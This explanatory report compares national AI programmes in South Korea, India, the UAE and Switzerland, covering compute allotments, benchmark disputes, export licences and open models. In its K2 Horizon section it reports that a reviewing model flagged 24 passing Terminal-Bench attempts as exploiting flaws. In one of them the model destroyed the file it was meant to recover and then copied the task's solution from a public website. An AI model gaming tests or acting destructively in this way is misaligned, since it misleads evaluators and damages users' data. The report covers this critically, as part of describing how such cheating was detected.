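### How the highest-scoring model came last

The Artificial Analysis index supplied 25 of the 40 benchmark points. The other 15 came from tests by the National Information Society Agency, a public body, in areas such as mathematics, Korean and safety. *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개* (서, 2026) gives the top and average scores for each part. Motif got 11.9 of the 25 index points, and the average was 9.48.

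These numbers are consistent with the ministry dividing each index score by four. Motif complained that its 16-point lead over LG had shrunk to about four, as expected when a 100-point scale is converted to 25 points. But the choice of scale mattered a great deal, because even the best contestant earned less than half of the available points. The index therefore separated the teams by much less than its official weight suggests.

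If the ministry had given the best contestant all 25 points and the others a proportionate share, SK Telecom and Upstage would each have finished with about 80 points, Motif with 79 and LG with just under 78. Motif would have gone through instead of LG.

Motif still finished 3.2 points behind LG in total after leading by about four on the index, so it lost roughly seven points to LG in the other parts. The experts' highest and lowest scores were only 2.4 points apart, and the agency's tests also produced small differences, so about half of Motif's loss, and possibly more, must have come from users.

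Two groups of users awarded points. The heads of 49 AI startups could award up to 15, and 185 members of the public could award up to ten. The ministry had selected the members of the public at random from about 1,400 volunteers, and says their ratings did not affect who advanced.

Ryu explained that Motif's model was technically excellent but less usable than the others. Motif asked whether the users had known whose model they were rating. The question is fair, because Motif is a startup competing with LG and SK Telecom, and people may trust a familiar name. The company said it wanted the scoring explained and was not trying to win its place back. The public agency that runs the contest rejected Motif's objection on 10 September, according to *모티프 독파모 이의제기 기각* (김, 2026).

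### Pressure to score on benchmarks

A contest with a fixed test date rewards teams for preparing for the test. In August the American data company AfterQuery announced on LinkedIn that it had been the only data partner for Motif 3. The company finds a model's weak areas on benchmarks and sells data and training methods to improve them. 서 (2026) reports in *'독파모 탈락' 모티프 대표 '벤치맥싱 아니다' 항변* that AfterQuery advertised Motif 3's results on several tests, two of which were then part of the Artificial Analysis index.

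Lim Jung-hwan, Motif's chief executive, said the company had bought data on many kinds of agent tasks to make the model generally more useful. He argued that a model's scores naturally rise as it gets better at such tasks. Others in the industry said Motif should have published how it used the data and what difference the data made. SK Telecom had disclosed that its consortium included a data company, Selectstar.

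The ministry asked Artificial Analysis to investigate. The company found no proof of systematic memorisation or overfitting, meaning training that fits a model so closely to particular examples that it does worse on new ones (안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억*). This makes outright cheating unlikely. But training a model on many tasks like those in a test may raise its score more than its usefulness, even if it memorises no answers. Motif's poor user ratings could reflect this or a preference for familiar brands.

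The way AfterQuery found its customers is better evidence of pressure. It reportedly offered contestants help with benchmarks around an academic conference in July, a few weeks before the evaluation. Whatever Motif intended, the contest had created a market for help in raising scores.

Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon seems to have reached a similar view. He wrote in September that the project should next aim for models that people choose to use, since many Korean workplaces still rely on Chinese open-weight models. He also said the government should worry less about which teams to eliminate and more about how to develop promising ones (서 (2026), in *배경훈 부총리 "독파모 계속된다*).

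### More chips per team, but still too few

Eliminating teams concentrated the chips among those that remained. South Korea planned about 500 chips for each of five teams, then supplied about 768 Nvidia B200s to each of four. It promised about 1,000 to each of three for the second half of 2026. A surviving team's allotment doubled in a year, while the total rose only from about 2,500 to 3,000.

The ministry estimates that renting one team's chips for six months would cost ₩40 billion, or about $30 million. This is nearly $7 per GPU-hour, about twice the price assumed earlier for Mistral's chips.

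If each chip has a peak speed of 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP per second and runs at 40% utilisation, 1,000 of them deliver about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP in six months. Mistral's Large 4 used an estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP in two months. A Korean team that used its whole allotment on one run would fall short of that total, though its members can add their own chips.

Ryu said the companies and experts he consulted agreed that splitting chips among competitors could not close the gap with the frontier (안, 2026, *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*). He traced the ministry's doubts to April 2026, when Anthropic presented Claude Mythos Preview. Han Dong-hoon, an independent member of parliament, replied that American and Chinese models had already been advancing when Korea planned the contest.

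### A second project with pooled resources

The South Korean government now plans to invest ₩4.7 trillion in a separate frontier project, perhaps through a new company that several developers would join. Private investors would have to match the government's investment. Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, reports that the funding would pay for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and for training data.

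South Korea's parliament passed the 2027 budget on 2 December 2026. The news site ZDNet Korea reports ₩4.6 trillion for the frontier model (김 (2026), in *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부*). This is probably the same money as in the September budget proposal, which listed ₩3.85 trillion for chips, ₩0.8 trillion for data and ₩25 billion for training researchers, a total of ₩4.675 trillion (서 (2026), in *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입*).

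At that price each chip would cost about $285,000, nearly five times the amount per chip in Mistral's loan, including installation and running costs. Newer chips cost more, but hardly that much more. The sum may include buildings and power, or the ministry may be counting units that contain several processors. Until the ministry explains the figure, the 10,000-chip count is a poor guide to how much computing power Korea will get.

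Ryu thinks competing with the richest American companies is unrealistic and aims for a model close to the best Chinese ones. The ministry planned to invite applications after the budget passed and choose the recipients around February 2027, so the project does not yet have a builder or any chips.

SK Telecom, Upstage and LG are still in the contest and are working towards a third evaluation. The ministry expects to choose two finalists in mid-February 2027 and intends to give each of them 1,000 chips throughout 2027. The finalists may adapt their models for particular industries or join the frontier project, but they are not guaranteed a place in it.

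Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, doubts that the two projects can coexist. He says in Lee (2026), *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, that if the frontier project succeeds, companies and public bodies will use its model rather than those of the contest's winners. Bae answers that industry also needs cheaper, faster models for specialised work. That is reasonable, but the two finalists, with 1,000 chips each, would then be competing with small open-weight models from China.

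Concentration also disadvantages those left out. Ryu admitted that the contest had stigmatised the companies it eliminated. Naver Cloud recovered quickly and in September won a state project to build a cybersecurity model, according to The Korea Herald's *Naver Cloud selected for govt.-backed cybersecurity AI model project* (2026). Motif is much smaller, and the ministry has ruled out special help for it. Ko Byoung-chul, a computer scientist at Keimyung University, told ZDNet Korea that the government should reserve some of its new chips for small companies and university laboratories.

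### India's subsidised chips

India approved its IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, with a budget of ₹10,372 crore (about $1.2 billion) over five years. The mission owns few chips. It invites private data-centre companies to quote a price for each type of chip, then asks the others to match the lowest quote. Startups, universities and public bodies apply for time on these chips, and the mission pays up to 40% of the bill.

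By late 2025 the participating companies had offered about 38,000 chips. The government said the average subsidised price was about ₹65 (75 US cents) per hour. India can expand the pool quickly without building data centres, but it will own none of the machines, as is the case with Canada's subsidy for Cohere.

The mission also chose developers to build Indian foundation models. The first, chosen in April 2025, was Sarvam AI, a startup in Bengaluru. By September there were twelve, including BharatGen, a consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, and companies working on speech, medicine and materials.

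India's mission pays developers in stages as they meet milestones and has no scheduled elimination rounds. A weak project can lose support, but not because another project succeeds.

### Sarvam AI

Vivek Raghavan and Pratyush Kumar founded Sarvam in 2023, after working on language technology at AI4Bharat, a research centre in Chennai. The mission allotted the company 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips for six months.

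The subsidy was about ₹99 crore, or $11 million. If it covered the full 40% of the cost, the total was about ₹247 crore for 18 million GPU-hours, or ₹138 (about $1.60) per GPU-hour. The Korean ministry's estimate is more than four times as high. A B200 is over twice as fast as an H100, so India was paying roughly half as much for the same amount of computation.

Sarvam's first model after its selection, Sarvam-M, was a disappointment. Released in May 2025, it was a 24-billion-parameter adaptation of Mistral Small. Critics pointed out that only a few hundred people had downloaded it in its first two days. It would have failed the Korean test of independence, since almost all of it had started as Mistral's trained weights, but Sarvam had not built it as its national model.

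The company presented two models that it had trained from scratch at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, and published their weights under Apache 2.0 in March. Both are mixtures of experts:

| Model | Parameters | Active per token | Training tokens | Estimated training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam 30B | 30 billion | 2.4 billion | 16 trillion | 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Sarvam 105B | 105 billion | 10.3 billion | 12 trillion | 7.4 × 10^23 FLOP |

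The last column assumes six operations per active parameter per token. The two runs together come to about 10^24 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, 4,096 H100s could deliver about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP in six months, so the final runs used only about 4% of what Sarvam's allotment could theoretically provide. The real share was certainly higher, because models with so few active parameters run less efficiently, and experiments and later training use many chip-hours. Chips may also have arrived late. Even so, the number of chips probably did not limit the size of Sarvam's models.

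In March 2026, Artificial Analysis scored Sarvam 105B at 18 and Sarvam 30B at 12. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an older open-weight model similar in size to Sarvam 105B, scored 33. An Indian company that wants a general model for work in English therefore has little reason to choose one of Sarvam's.

Sarvam designed the models for India's 22 official languages, which that index does not test. In Sarvam's own comparisons, graders preferred the larger model's answers in Indian languages about 90% of the time. Sarvam chose the questions and the competitors, so an outside test would be stronger evidence. The result is still plausible because most foreign developers put little effort into languages such as Odia or Assamese.

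### What the states get for their support

India's clearest benefit from the subsidy is the published weights, which any Indian company or ministry can run without paying Sarvam. The programme's terms also let the state buy shares in the developers it supports. Sarvam had to find up to ₹148 crore for its share of the computing bill, a large sum for a young company, and selling shares to the state would be one way to cover it. The subsidy also helps create a supplier for public services. Sarvam works, for example, with the authority that runs Aadhaar, India's national identity system.

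Korea's contestants likewise publish models in return for chips. The government also wants to use Korean models in a programme to give every citizen access to an AI chatbot and agents. It has budgeted ₩250 billion for the programme in 2027, expects it to serve ten million people a day, and has chosen consortia led by Kakao, SK Telecom and KT to run it. Surviving a round can therefore help a company win public customers as well as chips.

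Under the frontier project, the state would also take shares. The ministry says it wants the public to benefit from any profits, and the state-owned Korea Development Bank will review the investment. But if the money goes into a new company that the developers only partly own, their best researchers may prefer to keep their most valuable work inside the developers' own companies.

### A few teams or many

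India gave Sarvam 4,096 H100s, which have nearly twice the combined peak speed of the 1,000 B200s that each surviving Korean team receives, even though Korea's method is supposed to concentrate chips and India's to spread them thinly. India could give one lab this much computing power because its pool was more than ten times as large as the Korean contest's and its chip-hours were cheaper.

India spreads its support thinly across twelve developers. Sarvam, the best known, received a subsidy worth about 1% of the mission's budget. The developers also have very different aims, and a company that builds voice software learns little about training a large general model. Backing many companies gives India more chances of a useful product in some field, but it leaves fewer people working on any one large model.

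Chips alone do not explain the difference in results. LG's K-EXAONE scored 32 in January 2026, although the contest had initially promised LG only about 500 chips. Sarvam 105B scored 18, apparently on the same version of the index. LG had been training language models since 2021 and had a wealthy parent company. The contest selected teams that already had advantages like these.

Competition may have made the Korean teams work faster. SK Telecom and Upstage each produced two large models in about a year, and SK Telecom says its second scored an average of 32 percentage points higher than its first across 14 benchmarks. Foreign developers also improved their models quickly over the same months, without any threat of elimination, so it is hard to tell how much the contest contributed.

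## The United Arab Emirates: labs owned by the state and its university

In the United Arab Emirates (UAE), a federation of seven monarchies, the state owns the labs, whereas South Korea and India give chips to companies they do not own. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) makes the Falcon language models. The Institute of Foundation Models, part of Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), makes the K2 models. G42, a company chaired by a senior member of the ruling family, builds data centres and sells AI services.

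All three have their headquarters in Abu Dhabi, the richest of the seven emirates. Abu Dhabi has plenty of money and energy, but it cannot freely buy the most advanced US AI chips, because since 2023 the United States has required a licence to export them to the UAE.

### Who runs the three organisations

TII belongs to the Advanced Technology Research Council, an Abu Dhabi government body led by Faisal Al Bannai. The government pays for TII's research, and a sister company, AI71, sells products built on TII's Falcon models. In September 2023 TII released Falcon 180B, then one of the largest open-weight models. It trained the model on up to 4,096 Nvidia chips rented from Amazon's cloud. TII's later models are much smaller. The largest in the Falcon-H1 family, from May 2025, has 34 billion parameters.

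Abu Dhabi founded MBZUAI in 2019 and funds it. Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs the state investment company Mubadala, chairs the university's board of trustees.

G42's ownership is more mixed. Microsoft, Mubadala and the American investment firm Silver Lake all hold shares. G42's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, has presented AI services as a possible export for the country, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. G42's companies include Khazna, which builds data centres, and Core42, which runs cloud services.

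Broadly, TII and the university do research and publish models, while G42 supplies computing and finds customers. But G42 and the university have also developed Arabic models together, and in 2025 they released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on the weights of Alibaba's Qwen.

Since 2024 an Abu Dhabi council on AI, chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon, has brought Al Mubarak, Al Bannai and Xiao together. They can move money or chips between projects without a contest like South Korea's. But while a Korean startup could make the ministry publish its scores, a researcher who thinks Abu Dhabi has backed the wrong lab has no similar way to complain.

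### Hiring in California and Paris

The UAE has about ten million people, most of them foreigners, so its labs have always recruited abroad. MBZUAI's president, Eric Xing, came from Carnegie Mellon University. The university has attracted graduate students by paying their fees and living costs.

It also opens labs where researchers already live. The Institute of Foundation Models, which the university launched in May 2025, works in Abu Dhabi, Silicon Valley and Paris (Cornelißen, *K2 Horizon*, 2026). The technical report on its latest models, *K2-Horizon* (2026), credits more than 90 people, some of whom may be students or outside collaborators. Mistral, by comparison, has about 300 scientists.

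The institute's Californian office lets it hire people without asking them to move, whereas European governments find it hard to persuade people to come home from California. But the UAE is paying for skills that may never reach Abu Dhabi, and an engineer who leaves the office will probably join an American company.

Staff in California also work under American law, whose export rules can cover technical knowledge that a company shares with foreigners. These rules generally exempt information that anyone can obtain, so they pose less risk to a lab that publishes everything than to one that keeps its methods secret.

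### How the institute trained K2 Horizon

The institute released six K2 Horizon models on 3 September 2026. The largest is a mixture of experts with 375 billion parameters, of which about 23.6 billion are active. In most of its layers, a router picks eight of 192 small networks for each token.

The model first learned to predict the next token in 15.1 trillion tokens of text. It then trained on another 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material to learn to handle documents of up to 512,000 tokens. About ten trillion tokens of the institute's training text were synthetic, meaning software had generated or rewritten them. The institute then trained five copies of the model by reinforcement learning, each on a different kind of work, such as search or the use of software tools. It merged their weights into one model and finally trained that model on examples of good answers.

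The rule of six operations per active parameter per token gives the training compute:

6 × 23.6 × 10^9 × 17.0 × 10^12 ≈ 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP

This is about an eighth of the estimate for Mistral Large 4. It leaves out the final stages and the work that the institute threw away. It is also less than Abu Dhabi's labs have spent on other models:

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated training compute |
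|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B (2023) | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| K2-V2 (2025) | 70 billion | 12 trillion | 5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| K2 Horizon 32B (2026) | 32 billion | 23.8 trillion | 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP |
| K2 Horizon 375B (2026) | 23.6 billion | 17.0 trillion | 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP |

The 32-billion-parameter model took nearly twice as much compute as the flagship because it uses all its parameters for every token. The whole family took about 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

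The institute used Nvidia H200 chips. At the speed and utilisation assumed earlier for an H100, the flagship needed about 1.7 million GPU-hours, or roughly 800 chips for three months. At $2 per GPU-hour, the flagship would cost $3.3 million and all six models about $13 million. Real costs were higher, partly because the institute had to repeat parts of the run.

*K2-Horizon* describes those repeats in unusual detail. Sometimes the model's prediction error, or loss, suddenly jumped, and the software restarted training from a saved copy. Near step 199,555 of the first phase, the loss rose from about 0.9 to about 18. Restarting from just before the jump usually led to another jump at almost the same step, until engineers went back to step 196,000. A few hundred steps later the loss jumped again, and the software restarted from one saved copy more than forty times before engineers again went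 further back.

Other newcomers can learn from this record, since commercial labs seldom publish one.

### What the institute publishes

The release includes the final weights, 380 intermediate versions, 21.6 terabytes of training data, the training logs and the code. Nearly all of it is under the Apache 2.0 licence. The institute provides tools to regenerate the data for the later training stages, which is enough to make the model fully open. Swiss universities have done something similar with their Apertus model.

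The data came out after the weights. On 4 September, Cornelißen found that two datasets named on the model pages were not public, and that the flagship's data and training code were promised on its page for later release. The November report lists them as released.

*UAE's AI university introduces world's largest 'fully open' models* (Combs, 2026) reports the institute's claim to this record. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra is larger, with 550 billion parameters, but the claim is reasonable because Nvidia has published only part of the training data for its Nemotron models.

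The languages are more surprising for a state-funded project. Cornelißen checked the model pages, which listed English for all six models and Chinese for the smallest, but not Arabic. The previous year's report, *K2-V2* (2025), had described multilingual training data with a focus on Arabic, so the new models can probably handle some Arabic. Still, K2 seems intended more to gain standing among researchers than to serve the UAE's own residents. The country's other models, such as Falcon Arabic, cover the local language.

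### Claims and independent scores

The flagship scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index on the day of its release, 30 points more than its predecessor, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026). If the predecessor was K2-V2, the institute made that gain with about half as much training compute. Better data and a more efficient design must have helped. The later training also helped. The flagship's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line, rose from 38% to 70% during the reinforcement learning and final stages, whereas K2-V2 had received only simple fine-tuning.

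That equals the August score of the Korean model Motif 3 and is nine points above that of the October preview of Mistral Large 4, though the index may have changed between those dates.

The institute claims that its flagship ranks first or second on most agent and coding tests against four open-weight models from around the same time. The strongest of the four was Z.ai's GLM-5.2, although Z.ai had already released GLM-5.3. The comparison also omits Moonshot's Kimi K3.

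Both appear in another of the institute's tests, in which models had to find 717 known errors in 200 mathematics papers. K2 Horizon found 36%, Kimi K3 49%, GLM-5.3 52% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 77%. The institute had not trained K2 Horizon for this task, but the result suggests that its place near the top depended partly on which models it was compared with.

The institute was more careful about cheating. It had an OpenAI model review the 500 Terminal-Bench attempts that passed, and that model flagged 24 as exploiting a flaw or finding the answer. In one, K2 Horizon accidentally destroyed the file it was supposed to recover, then found the task's solution on a public website. Counting all 24 as failures lowers the score from 70.2% to 66.9%.

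The institute also ran its own safety tests. They did not cover help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, which is a large omission because nobody can withdraw the weights once they are released.

### Microsoft's stake in G42

Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, and its president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. American officials had worried that G42 might pass technology to China. Before the deal, G42 had started to remove Huawei equipment and sell its shares in Chinese companies.

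Microsoft and G42 also signed a security agreement worked out with both governments. G42 promised to protect the technology, check who its customers were and obey American export rules. According to press reports at the time, Microsoft could seek financial penalties through arbitration in London if G42 broke its promises. G42 has since published a safety framework.

This makes a private supplier the first enforcer of American policy. Microsoft can see more of how customers use its cloud than an official in Washington can. But it has committed $15.2 billion to the UAE for 2023 to 2029, which gives it a reason to avoid a dispute.

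### Who gets the licensed chips

In May 2025 the UAE and the United States agreed on a framework for cooperation in AI. According to Reuters, a preliminary version would have let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies with data centres in the country. The UAE also promised to invest in American data centres at least as large as those in the UAE, and to prevent anyone from diverting chips to other countries.

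The licences reported in 2025 were much smaller:

| Approval or plan | Recipient | Number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Licences under President Biden | Microsoft | Equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s |
| Licences of September 2025 | Microsoft | Equivalent of another 60,400 A100s |
| Approval of November 2025 | G42 | Up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s or their equivalent |
| Preliminary plan of May 2025 | G42 | Up to 100,000 a year |
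| Preliminary plan of May 2025 | American companies | Up to 400,000 a year |

A GB300 is about eight times as fast as an A100, so the approval for G42 covered over three times as much computing power as both sets of Microsoft licences combined. The US Commerce Department attached security and reporting requirements to the approval.

If G42 used all 35,000 chips for one 90-day training run at 40% utilisation, they would deliver about 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP. That is 13 times the estimate for Mistral Large 4, and close to what the cluster of 100,000 older chips would deliver. One per cent of the chips G42 is licensed to buy could repeat the K2 Horizon flagship's training run in 80 days. In principle, American licences already allow Abu Dhabi to train a much larger model than any it has published. Whether it does depends on how many of the chips G42 keeps for local labs rather than renting to foreign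 customers.

### Stargate UAE

OpenAI is the largest foreign customer. G42 is building Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster that OpenAI and Oracle plan to operate, with Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank as partners. It is the first part of a planned five-gigawatt campus, which the UAE and US presidents unveiled in Abu Dhabi (U.S. Department of Commerce, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1*, 2025). At full size, the campus could use a quarter as much power as the whole UAE currently does, according to Zanon (*UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, 2026).

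Very little of the UAE-US AI campus exists so far. On 8 December, Nagraj (2026) reported in *UAE–US AI Campus* that G42 had completed two buildings for the first 200 megawatts. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* adds that the site is now entering commissioning, when engineers test the power, cooling and other equipment. In October G42 still expected the 200 megawatts to be operating in 2026, which leaves only a few weeks.

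OpenAI and Oracle are to operate the UAE's 200-megawatt cluster, so local labs will probably not get most of its capacity. Mistral is aiming for the same amount of power, enough for about 76,000 chips, by the end of 2027.

War has also changed the plans. Iran named the campus as a target during its war with the United States. The Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah reported in September 2026 that state-backed companies had kept building, after taking measures to protect workers at the height of the fighting. The same month, *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that the UAE would replace the single campus with a network of smaller, hardened sites. G42's preparations for the next phase at the original site seem inconsistent with that report. Perhaps the government will finish what it has started there and put later capacity elsewhere. Spreading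 out the chips protects them better but makes it harder to use them all for one training run.

### Whether a lab that needs licences is independent

Critics say that Abu Dhabi's labs are only as independent as Washington allows. The United States can refuse the next licence or add conditions to it, and the order of June 2026 showed how fast it can act even against customers in friendly countries. The approvals may also depend on who is in power. In spring 2025, while the governments were negotiating over chips, the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX, which Sheikh Tahnoon chairs, used a digital currency from the Trump family's crypto company to make a $2 billion investment. The White House denied any connection, but a later administration may take a less friendly view of the arrangement.

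Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, reply that no country is fully independent in AI and that governments should choose how much dependence to accept. The two authors, who work at the consultancy Accenture, measure openness to foreign partners, O, on a scale from 0 to 1. Openness brings benefits that grow more and more slowly, while the cost of exposure rises steadily. A government should open up until one more step costs as much as it brings:

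(1 − α) × gk / (1 + kO) = λp

Here α is the weight that the government gives to sovereignty, g and k describe the benefits of openness, p is the harm from exposure, and λ is how much the government minds that harm. If α is 0.5, g is 1, k is 10 and λp is 0.8, the best level of openness is about 0.53. If λp doubles, the best level falls to about 0.21. For the UAE and Saudi Arabia, the paper recommends a level between the two extremes, with safeguards.

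The model helps rebut the idea that sovereignty is all or nothing, but it treats exposure as a harm that rises smoothly. A licence refusal is abrupt. A country can have excellent terms for years and then get no new chips at all, so its government has to plan for a cutoff as well as for average conditions.

The UAE also has some influence. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that OpenAI signed agreements in Abu Dhabi covering energy, investment and public services, and that regional funds were reportedly discussing joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. American companies that need Gulf money and data centres will lobby for the licences to continue. That makes a sudden refusal less likely, though Anthropic's commercial importance did not protect it in June.

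A lab's dependence on the US government grows with the size of the models it trains. The entire K2 Horizon family needed the equivalent of about 3,000 H200s for three months. An export ban would not stop chips already installed, so the university is fairly independent at this scale. A lab that wanted to match OpenAI would need new chips every year and would depend completely on the US government for them.

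### State ownership without elections

The other objection is that the state, which owns the labs, faces few checks if it misuses them. In a democracy, journalists, judges or voters may stop a government from misusing a national lab. UAE citizens cannot vote their rulers out, and the courts have imprisoned critics of the government. The chairman of G42, Abu Dhabi's main AI company, also oversees national security, and the press is not free to investigate him.

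The history of some of the people and companies involved adds weight to this concern. In 2019 *The New York Times* reported that American officials believed ToTok, a popular messaging app, was a tool for Emirati spying. Company records linked the app to G42, and ToTok's founders denied the accusation. Al Bannai, whose council owns TII, had earlier founded the cybersecurity company DarkMatter. Reuters reported in 2019 that former American intelligence officers working there had helped to hack the phones of activists and journalists. In 2018 Al Bannai had denied that the company took part in hacking. Xiao ran a DarkMatter subsidiary before he joined G42.

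A state can watch its residents without a frontier lab, using face recognition and phone hacking, but language models can also read and summarise millions of messages, which used to take a large staff. Singh and Sengupta write that the UAE is working with Microsoft and Core42 to become the first fully "AI-native" government by 2027. Such a system could make public services much better, but it would also put a great deal of information about residents within reach of a company that the national security adviser chairs.

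The university's defenders can point to its openness, since anyone can search K2's training data for propaganda, run the model outside the UAE and retrain it. This is a good answer for foreign users, who have more ways to check K2 than a closed American model.

The institute has also tested how its model handles domestic politics. In one test, K2 Horizon refused 99.5% of harmful requests about Emirati government bodies, members of the royal family and other local subjects. Another test asks leading questions about controversial matters, to which the institute wants balanced answers. The model declined to answer 12% of these questions and gave fully neutral answers to 71%. Kimi K3 and a DeepSeek model scored lower for neutrality.

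The lab's owner has an interest in what counts as harmful or neutral. Refusing to help someone threaten an official is welcome, but refusing to discuss an official's business dealings would be censorship, and both count equally towards a refusal rate. Neutrality is also the wrong aim when one side of a dispute is right. Human rights groups could put their own questions to the downloaded model.

Openness does less for UAE residents. They can download K2, but have no say over which models Core42 runs for the government or what data it gives those models. Microsoft's agreement with G42 offers some outside control, but residents are not a party to it, so any complaint has to come from Microsoft, which wants to keep doing business in Abu Dhabi.

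## Apertus: Swiss universities on a national supercomputer

Switzerland's Apertus (Latin for "open"), like Abu Dhabi's K2, is a fully open model from a university project. ETH Zurich and EPFL, the country's two federal institutes of technology, released it in September 2025 with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), which is part of ETH Zurich. They trained it on Alps, a public supercomputer in Lugano that they share with other scientists.

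### Who decides and who pays

ETH Zurich and EPFL started the Swiss AI Initiative in December 2023 to build open models and apply them in fields such as health and education. The initiative has no shareholders. According to the initiative, a steering committee on which the two universities have equal votes appoints its scientific leads, distributes resources and sets its direction. CSCS has only an observer on the committee.

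The two universities' AI centres have since formed the Swiss National AI Institute, which now runs the initiative. The ETH Board's *ETH Zurich and EPFL enhance collaboration to boost AI in Switzerland* describes the same equal split in the institute's supervisory, management and research bodies. Neither university can outvote the other, so a serious disagreement could hold up the project.

The steering committee has four professors, two from each university. The two from EPFL, Martin Jaggi and Antoine Bosselut, also lead Apertus with Imanol Schlag, a research scientist at ETH Zurich. Jaggi and Bosselut therefore help decide how many resources go to their own project, which is the initiative's best known. This is hard to avoid in a small country, where few other people know enough about training large models to judge the request.

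The researchers work for their own institutions. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025), the model's technical report, lists about 100 people. All 17 members of the core team belong to EPFL, ETH Zurich or both. CSCS contributed more than a dozen people, and two lawyers from the Swiss firm Vischer advised on the use of data.

According to the Swiss AI Initiative's *4th Large Project Call*, CSCS initially gave the initiative more than ten million GPU-hours, and the ETH Domain, the group of federal institutes that includes both universities, added CHF 20 million. That would employ 40 people for four years at a full cost of CHF 125,000 per person per year, but it also has to cover the initiative's other projects. Companies can contribute too, and the telecom company Swisscom is a strategic partner.

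### Getting time on Alps

Alps has 10,752 Nvidia GH200 chips, about twice as many as Britain's Isambard-AI. Running nonstop, they would deliver 94 million GPU-hours a year. The initiative's starting allotment was a little over a tenth of that.

CSCS awarded Apertus its computing time as a research grant. Other groups apply through calls for large projects and can request more than 500,000 GPU-hours. An earlier call, described in EPFL's *Swiss AI Initiative*, also offered CHF 2 million for staff and research costs, with at most CHF 1 million per project. It included 48 months of engineers' time, shared among all the winners. Projects in the 2026 call last one year, according to EPFL.

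The main training run of the larger Apertus model took about six million GPU-hours, as much as 12 grants of 500,000. Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads the project's community work, admits that people disagree about this use of public computers, as Ibrahim (2026) reports in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*

Six million GPU-hours would cost $12 million at an assumed $2 per hour. That count excludes failures, downtime and the slow early weeks. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that a repeat would realistically take 90 days on 4,096 chips, or 8.8 million GPU-hours, at a cost of about $18 million. The run itself used an estimated 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity, all from hydropower.

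### The training run

Apertus comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The team trained both on 15 trillion tokens of text in 1,811 languages, about 40% of it in languages other than English. The team began training the larger model on 2,048 chips and later moved to 4,096.

The rule of six operations per parameter per token gives its training compute:

6 × 70 × 10^9 × 15 × 10^12 = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

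Hernández-Cano and colleagues put the total at 6.74 × 10^24, about 7% more. They added up the operations in each part of the network, including one that the simple rule ignores. To process a token, the model compares it with other tokens in the same stretch of text. In training, this costs roughly 12 × layers × width × length of the text, where width is the number of values that represent each token inside the model. For the larger Apertus model this comes to:

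12 × 80 × 8,192 × 4,096 ≈ 3.2 × 10^10 FLOP per token

Adding that to the 4.2 × 10^11 from the simple rule brings the total to 6.8 × 10^24, within 1% of the team's figure.

Apertus's total training compute is about a third of the estimate for Mistral Large 4 and two-thirds of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. It implies that the chips ran at about 31% of their peak speed, below the 40% assumed elsewhere for other labs.

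Unlike the K2 Horizon team, the Swiss team saw no major jump in either model's error during training. The larger model returned an invalid number only once, probably because of faulty hardware, and the engineers went back to a saved copy. The team also tried training the smaller model with less precise arithmetic. This made training 26% faster, but the error rose sharply after 300 billion tokens and the team gave it up.

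### Respecting opt-outs in old data

A public university can't easily defend a model built on text whose owners wanted it kept out of AI, and it has less reason than a company to hide where its data came from. The Apertus team therefore published the code that rebuilds the training data, along with the training code and intermediate versions of the models. OSAI Index's *Apertus*, an entry in an outside index of AI models' openness, confirms that the training data are available and documented.

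Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell automated crawlers which pages to leave alone. Developers who respect these files usually check them when they collect a page. But many owners only began to block AI crawlers after their sites were in the public datasets.

The Apertus team applied websites' newer crawling rules to older copies of their pages. It listed the million English-language sites that supplied the most text and the million largest in other languages, then fetched their robots.txt files as of January 2025. If a site blocked any of 11 AI crawlers, such as OpenAI's or Anthropic's, the team removed the blocked content from every copy made since 2013. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of those in other languages.

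The team goes further than most developers to respect opt-outs, but its method has gaps. It kept text from sites that had no robots.txt file or had gone offline. Owners who opted out after January 2025 were too late for the first version, and a newspaper that blocks crawlers can do little about copies of its articles on other sites.

The team also replaced email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers with markers. In nine languages, it removed the 5% of documents that a classifier rated most toxic. It added a little harmless "poisoned" text so that researchers could study how such material affects a model.

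### Stopping the model from reciting its sources

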